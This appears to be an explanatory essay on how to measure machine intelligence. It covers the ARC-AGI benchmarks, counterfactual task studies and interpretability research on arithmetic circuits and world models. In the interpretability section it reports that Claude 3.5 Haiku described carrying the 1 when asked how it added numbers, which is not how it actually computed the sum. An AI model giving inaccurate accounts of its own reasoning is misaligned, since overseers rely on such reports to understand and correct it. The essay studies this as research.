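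*I* = average over tasks of [*w* × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

*I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks. For each task, θ is the skill level the system has to reach, and *w* is a weight for how much that skill matters. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, *p*(*C*) is the probability of that course, and Σ sums over all such courses. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system has to work out for itself after training. *P* is how much of the solution was built in from the start, and *E* is how much relevant information the system got from experience.

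Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, with *w*, θ and *p*(*C*) all equal to 1, *GD* at 0.5 and *P* at 0.2. If *E* is 0.3 for the first system and 4.8 for the second, the first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1.

Nobody can calculate either measure exactly, because both depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can find. So experimenters look for problems that a model is unlikely to have been trained on.

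### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models eleven familiar tasks, each in a normal and an altered version. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten but much worse in other bases. It told legal chess openings from illegal ones nearly 90% of the time, but did little better than guessing when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Wu's team also asked simple questions to check whether the model had understood each change, and it usually had.

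GPT-4 still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so it was not only reciting. It also did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. That suggests its skill depended partly on how often similar problems came up in its training.

Another dispute was about analogies between strings of letters. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become? Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, *abcd* becomes *abcm* and *ijkl* becomes *ijke*. Across all the alphabets they tested, people averaged about 75% correct and GPT-4 about 45%. Only the models got much worse as more letters were moved.

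Webb and his colleagues replied that an altered alphabet requires the model to count positions in a list, which language models were bad at for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. This is a fair defense of the model's ability to see an analogy, but it is less convincing as evidence that the model alone could do what the students did, since the students had no computer to help them.

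In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but the strongest models' scores barely changed. Adding irrelevant information lowered scores much more. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are rather small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Additions like this lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5 percentage points, and those of the weakest models by up to 65.

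People also fail altered problems. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from the numbers. In a study of adults, Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check a rule. When the rule was about the drinking age, 29 of 40 chose correctly. None did when the same logical problem used letters and numbers instead of drinks and ages. These students had general intelligence despite the drop in performance, so an experimenter needs to give people the same altered problems before drawing conclusions about a machine.

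The models in these experiments are now out of date. A current agent can write a program that adds in any base, and a model that scores 94% on FrontierMath is unlikely to fail a school problem because its numbers have changed. Models may still struggle with unfamiliar rules. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) invented a game called FLUX and described its rules in ordinary language. Language models won about 11% of their games, while agents trained by reinforcement learning won about 79%. But the agents had practised in a simulation of the game, which would count against them under Chollet's formula. The language models also made illegal moves and lost track of the state of play, which is more worrying than the gap in win rates.

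### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles that got longer while the rules stayed the same. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out every move.

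Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well up to a certain number of disks and then failed completely. As they approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, even though they were well under their length limit. They did no better when given the method for solving the puzzle.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits, and that the models' answers sometimes included a note that the list was being cut short. He is right about the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens a move, thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 Claude could write. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and Marcus pointed out that Claude already failed at eight.

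Small slips are a better explanation of the sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has a 77% chance of finishing eight disks without a mistake, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The model would seem to have suddenly lost the ability to reason, even though its accuracy per move hadn't changed. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a slip either.

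Lawsen also noticed that some of the puzzles have no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river, and no one may be with someone else's partner unless their own partner is also there. This is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers were wrong to count those cases as failures. But the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a handful in this much shorter puzzle. Because the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, this contrast is the paper's best evidence that the models relied on familiarity.

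Lawsen got good results on the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi by having models write a program that prints the moves. This counters the claim that they did not know the method, though knowing a textbook method is weak evidence of reasoning. Current agents can run such a program themselves, so the collapse in accuracy on larger puzzles no longer limits them much in practice. The Apple experiment mostly measured how long a model could carry out a procedure step by step without making a mistake.

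### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet published a test to go with his definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small example, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
3 . .      . . .      . 7 .      . . .      . . 4
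. . .  ->  . . .      . 7 .  ->  . 7 .      2 . .  ->  ?
. . 5      3 . 5      . . .      . 7 .      . . .
```

The colours fall to the bottom, so the answer has 2 and 4 in the corners of the bottom row. Real tasks have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and usually two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Each task has a different rule, and solving the tasks takes only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. In terms of the formula, Chollet was trying to keep *P* and *E* small and *GD* large.

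The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), reports that two people tried the private tasks of the first version and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. People can therefore solve 100% of these tasks, but the average person may not be able to. For *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to over 1,700 people, who averaged 76% on the easier set and 64% on the harder one.

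For years, language models hardly improved on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5%, costing about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher for about $12 per task. It cost less mostly because it made far fewer attempts in parallel. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

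The foundation also holds a competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won, working with an Austrian non-profit that announced the result in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. In the announcement, the non-profit's founder, Simon Frieder, said that what matters for AGI is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many tasks it can do after training.

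A high ARC score is weaker evidence that a model's skills carry over to new problems than it was supposed to be. The 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, far more practice than any person needs. Cognizant built a model with 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of GPT-3, and trained it only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one chip. The same design scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The model can do nothing except solve these puzzles, so high scores on them do not require general intelligence. Such scores are more impressive from a model that can also write software and was not designed around coloured grids.

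### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, and that later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1% on that level.

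The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A person who finished every level but took one and a half times as many actions as that player would score only 44%. So although people have solved every game, a typical person would not score 100%.

The best model at launch scored 0.37%. In July, when GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did so in less than two months. The table gives the main scores that ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal report.

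| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5, April | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

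The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the second setup, the surrounding software, or harness, keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the second setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup with maximum effort.

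The higher-scoring runs also cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,098 and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. At medium effort in the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, because it needed many more actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the foundation publishes these costs because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence.

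OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the memory problem in July. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, so "tripled" probably refers to a different set of games. Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings open to every customer are fair, but that software built for the benchmark is not. That seems right. People playing these games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the second column is the better comparison with people. The Decoder also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software written for particular games, scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

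The memory problem also casts doubt on earlier explanations of why models failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's review, in the spring, of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Often a model identified what individual actions did but never put that information together. In a game called cd82, Opus worked out by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it didn't work out that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy a picture. Models also mistook new games for old ones, as when GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout.

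OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, run with the two settings, solved all six levels of cd82, when no leading model had got past the first in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 was a newer model, so memory may not explain all of the improvement. Still, some of what looked like poor reasoning was probably forgetting caused by the test, which makes the earlier results weaker evidence than they seem that the models had no usable world model.

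Success on a test can overstate how well a model handles new problems, because the model may have practised on similar ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't prove it because Anthropic hasn't said what the training included.

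### What a perfect score is worth

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. GPT-6 Astra seems to have met that standard on these games, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people may one day date the arrival of AGI to around this model.

The foundation disagrees, and TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers' reason is that the games are closed and deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is much messier. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built compact symbolic descriptions of each game, which he had long argued AI needed. He said the key question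 was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks.

Faisal reports that Chollet and his colleagues plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. An obvious objection is that they change the standard each time a model does well. But Chollet had said in 2024, when o3 did so well, that AGI would have arrived once nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion a new test is legitimate, and no single test can settle whether AGI has arrived. The objection will be stronger if the new tasks are hard for ordinary people too, which is possible because few people come up with new ideas on demand.

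The tests have been better at exposing weaknesses than at confirming general intelligence. In March 2026 they showed that models that could do advanced mathematics did very badly at simple games, at least in the standard setup. The perfect scores in November show that this weakness is gone, and are evidence against the view that language models could never learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. They are much weaker evidence that models can learn a job over several months, which no ARC game requires.

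### Testing machines like babies and animals

Mitchell thinks researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machines' mental abilities. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that doesn't work as human minds do, and suggests borrowing the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. Babies and animals can't say what they are thinking, so psychologists have had to get good at ruling out other explanations for what they do.

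One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number. Giving him more sums would not have revealed this, because he would have got those right too, so Pfungst had to think of another way Hans could be succeeding and then test him without it.

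Research on babies shows how easily researchers can miss such an explanation. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues (2007) showed babies a puppet that helped a climber up a hill and another that pushed it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the puppet that had pushed it down.

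Mitchell applied this kind of scrutiny to puzzles like Chollet's in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), written with Claas Beger and others, which had models state the rule in words as well as produce the answer. When the models read the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but the models relied more often than people did on rules the designers hadn't intended, such as patterns in the numbers that stood for colours. When the models saw the grids as images, they got far fewer answers right, yet often described the intended rule correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images. The stated rules need checking too, because a model may not have reached its answer the way it says it did.

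## What is found inside trained networks

Researchers can check how a model reached an answer by examining its computation. In one way this is easier than studying a brain, because they can record every number inside the network and repeat the run with any of them changed. But each layer of a language model turns a token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and nobody decided what any of them should represent.

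Researchers read information out of a network's activations with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from them, such as whether a product review is favourable. If the probe works on new reviews, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A complicated probe may also have computed the fact itself, so researchers prefer the simplest probes, which only take weighted sums, and they try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

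Researchers find out what a network uses to produce its answers by altering its activations. They might set a few to zero and see which answers go wrong. Or they might run the network on "21 + 17", save some of the activations, and insert them while it works on "226 − 68". If 38 becomes a more likely answer, those activations help determine the result.

Researchers use tracing to work out how the steps in a network's computation connect. A single artificial neuron often has several unrelated roles, so researchers at Anthropic train a second network to imitate the first using parts that are easier to interpret, called features. *Circuit Tracing* describes how they use this "replacement model" to diagram, for one prompt at a time, which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the answer. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, they have to test it by altering the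 original network.

### Exact addition in a small network

The clearest success of these methods is on a very small problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

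The network had learned to add by rotation. On a clock, you can add 9 and 5 by turning the hour hand nine hours from twelve and then five more, so that it points to 2. The network does this on a circle with 113 positions. It turns the number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far the hand moves for each unit. It combines the angles for *a* and *b*, and gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

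One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is too high by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the other four, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

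Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, and slightly better than before without the other 95% of frequencies. They also found that the network had built the rotation method before its score on new sums jumped, which happened when training removed the memorised answers. For a while the network contained both the memorised answers and a general method, and its test score barely reflected the general method.

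So training by example can produce an exact method that no programmer supplied, but it doesn't always. The grokking depended on a training rule that penalised large parameters, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with other settings have learned different circuits for the same task. This network was also trained only on that task, whereas a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text.

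### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic, focusing on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They swapped activations between sums to find which parts of the model affected the answers, then examined individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

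Most of these neurons followed a rule that a person could recognise. One responded strongly to 226 − 68 because it responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Suppose another neuron responds to answers ending in 8, and a third to answers between 140 and 165. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", and placed it between memorising every sum and following a general procedure.

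They classified 91% of the important neurons as following such rules. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that type applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. The model could still solve many of these sums, partly because other rules supported the right answer. When the unaltered model got a sum wrong, it was usually because the rules that applied gave the right answer slightly too little support, not because too few rules applied.

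Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was selling to customers. For 36 + 59, it worked along two paths at the same time:

| Step | Rough path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Look up a sum | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | 6 + 9 ends in 5 |
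| Narrow down the answer | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |
| Combine the two | 95 | 95 |

The rough path allows several numbers around 92, and the exact path allows 85 and 105 as well as 95. Together they leave only 95. Nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying a 1.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and a model trained on human text would learn to describe it. Haiku learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, so its explanation is poor evidence of the method it used.

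### One mechanism for many tasks

The evidence on addition suggests that a model can use the same partial rules for different kinds of question. Needing a new set for each kind would be a serious weakness. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical observations and in academic references. In one case the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, though nothing in the reference indicated that this involved addition. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

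In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of reuse in Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving round the circle in which it represents the months. A group of 28 neurons in one layer helps with the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a different question about months, the model usually answered February.

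Llama had trouble converting the sum into a month. It often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but the researchers could recover the correct sum for 63% of the months questions it missed. In this example, it had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published by Goodfire, where several of the study's researchers work, explains how the neurons add. They represent a number as a position on each of several circles, and each position gives the remainder after division by a different number. For example, 17 is at 1 on the circle for two, 2 on the circle for five and 7 on the circle for ten. To add 6 and 8, the model adds separately on each circle and gets 0, 4 and 4, which fits 14. Those remainders also fit 4 and 24, so the model needs circles for larger numbers as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already reported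 a related method in three other models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

This makes "bag of heuristics" seem a slightly unfair name, at least for addition. A neuron that responds to even totals follows a partial rule, but it also does one part of addition by remainders. Enough of these parts together make a general method for small numbers. The two accounts also differ in scope, since Nikankin's group studied all four operations and found that nearly half the neurons important for each one were not important for the others. Goodfire concedes that its explanation is incomplete, because the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size before the answers changed reliably.

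A general method can still be unreliable. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model's wrong answers were often off by one in a single digit. These errors seem to come from how it carries. In the shorter sum 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so you carry 1 into the hundreds column. Qwen appears to hold something like the 1.51 and then round it down. This works well for 1.51, but if the columns had added up to 199, a tiny error could turn 1.99 into 2 and make the hundreds digit one too high. A pupil who works on paper avoids this problem because the carry is always a whole number.

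The researchers could often read the correct digit from Qwen's activations even when its output was wrong, and they used this to catch and correct many of the errors. The errors therefore did not come from a complete inability to carry.

### What counts as a world model

Arithmetic has fixed rules. It is harder to tell whether a network can represent a situation that it has only indirect evidence about. People disagree about this partly because they use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else.

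Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed testable criteria for a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a room through a camera. Its network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The model is learned if the same kind of simple function could not get the position directly from the camera image. It is causal if the network uses it to steer. They also require that the model not follow trivially from the task itself.

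Perfect performance alone doesn't meet these criteria. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of games, but it would be odd to call that list a model of the game. The criteria are still weaker than many people would want, because the network only has to represent the present state of the world, not work out what would happen if the robot turned left.

### Othello-GPT

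The best-known test case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When you place a disc, any line of your opponent's discs between it and another of yours changes to your colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million random games of Othello, each given only as a list of the squares played, in order. The network never saw a board or the rules, but only 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. They then chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it couldn't simply have memorised games.

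Their probes identified the contents of a square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a changed disc, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the new board, even when that position could never arise in a real game. However, the simplest probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, and the more complicated ones might have been working out the board themselves, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

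*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed that doubt. Earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network recorded which discs belonged to the player about to move. A simple probe for "mine" and "yours" was correct about 99.6% of the time. Adding to the activations also changed the network's record of the discs. Its predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors before the change and 0.1 after it, measured against the legal moves on the altered board.

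Much of an Othello board may be easy to guess, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated the score possible when ignoring every change of colour. The simple probe closed 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. By the criteria above, then, Othello-GPT has a world model.

The network can keep track of the board and also use shortcuts that don't rely on it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Few empty squares are left by then, and most of them are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole position.

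### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) think tests like these are too easy to pass. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Predicting one legal move is therefore weak evidence that a system has an accurate model of the game.

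They proposed looking further ahead. If two sequences lead to the same state, a system with the right model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the continuations it allows after each should differ wherever the continuations possible in the real world differ.

Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. The networks chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. A probe could also recover the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route-finding broke down when the researchers forced detours. This failure matters more than the flaws in the reconstructed map, because a driver with a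 sound map can recover from a wrong turn.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has discovered gravity. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it slightly further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's forces instead followed a law that made no physical sense, and the law was different for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens.

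The orbit result is a weaker objection than the taxi result. Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well without a theory of forces, and he clearly had a model of the solar system. Training a network only to predict positions does little to make it learn the forces behind them. The experiment still shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge that carries over to a new question, though people often assume it does.

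The same study also tested networks on Othello and found that they tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the full position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation. Training directly rewards information that affects the next move, while a disc that doesn't affect that move matters only later. This reconciles most of the findings. Othello-GPT does represent the board, but its representation is least reliable for the parts it doesn't need yet. The explanation also fits the theorem by Richens and his colleagues, under which only agents with goals more than one step away must have a world model.

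### Larger models

All these networks are tiny or trained for one purpose, so the work on Haiku is more relevant to the systems people use. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram included an intermediate step for Texas, as well as a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which Haiku could have memorised. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Haiku answered Sacramento.

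They also found that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku had written any of the second line, and altering them changed how the line ended. A system that produces one token at a time can evidently prepare for a later one. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan the rest or their tools missed the planning.

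The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the diagrams include only a small part of what the model does. The findings are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but very poor evidence of how common those mechanisms are. If these tools failed to find a world model in a network, the network could still have one.

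Haiku came out in October 2024 and, unlike today's leading models, is not a reasoning model. The arithmetic studies examined answers that a model gave immediately. The newer work on Llama and Qwen shows more reuse and a better-defined cause of error when small models add. But those models have a small fraction of GPT-3's parameters, and studying how they add can't show how a frontier model finds a mathematical proof.

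Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered, so the description couldn't have affected the answer. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, later steps can use that text. For example, the model can make a rough guess on one line and check it on the next. The written reasoning may still leave out whatever decided the answer. To understand such a model, researchers would have to follow a mechanism across thousands of tokens, not just through the layers that produce one.

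### People use heuristics too

If using partial rules ruled out intelligence, people wouldn't count as intelligent either. Most adults know that 6 + 9 is 15 without working it out, and many would do 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1. Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, but people's accounts of their own methods can be just as wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

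Brains also contain something like the maps that researchers look for in networks. Li and colleagues mention the "place cells" and "grid cells" that rats use to navigate. These cells don't rule out that rats also use heuristics, so there is no reason to assume that a network can't have both a world model and heuristics.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks this kind of reply misses the practical problem. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests would show only that those 120 entries were right. We trust a calculator because we have a simple theory of how it works. He argues that no one can have such a theory of a large neural network, because the theory would have to list billions of connections.

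The network that adds by rotation has many thousands of parameters, but five circles explain nearly everything it does, so a long list of connections can have a short explanation. No one has found an explanation like that for a whole language model, and there may not be one. We don't have one for surgeons or pilots either, but we trust them because of their training and record, and because they usually notice when something is going wrong.

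So a collection of heuristics is best judged by how much it covers and what happens when it fails. The evidence for broad coverage in language models is fairly good, since the same machinery for addition works in plain sums, calendars and academic references. The evidence on correcting errors is less favorable. The taxi networks could not recover from a detour, and Qwen wrote wrong digits even though the right ones were available in its activations.

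Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than they look. A model that can write out a sum, check it or run a program doesn't need perfect arithmetic in a single pass, just as a person with a pencil doesn't. Researchers can test whether the models of 2026 notice and repair their mistakes well enough by giving them long, unfamiliar tasks, which is much more direct than examining their neurons.

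## AI on open problems and in ordinary work

An open problem in mathematics is about as unfamiliar as a task can be, because a model has no solution to copy from its training data. Capable people have usually tried the problem and failed, which allows a comparison with humans. A success can still mislead if a company tried thousands of problems and announced the few that turned out to be easy, or if a mathematician supplied the important idea and left the machine to fill in the details. The Riemann hypothesis is a good case for examining both doubts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann posed the problem.

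### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as you count upwards, making up 25% of the numbers to 100 but about 7.8% of those to a million. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple way to state the hypothesis. Suppose each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, independently of the others. Adding up these probabilities to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error in predicting the number of primes up to *n* this way never grows much faster than √*n*, roughly what you would expect from chance.

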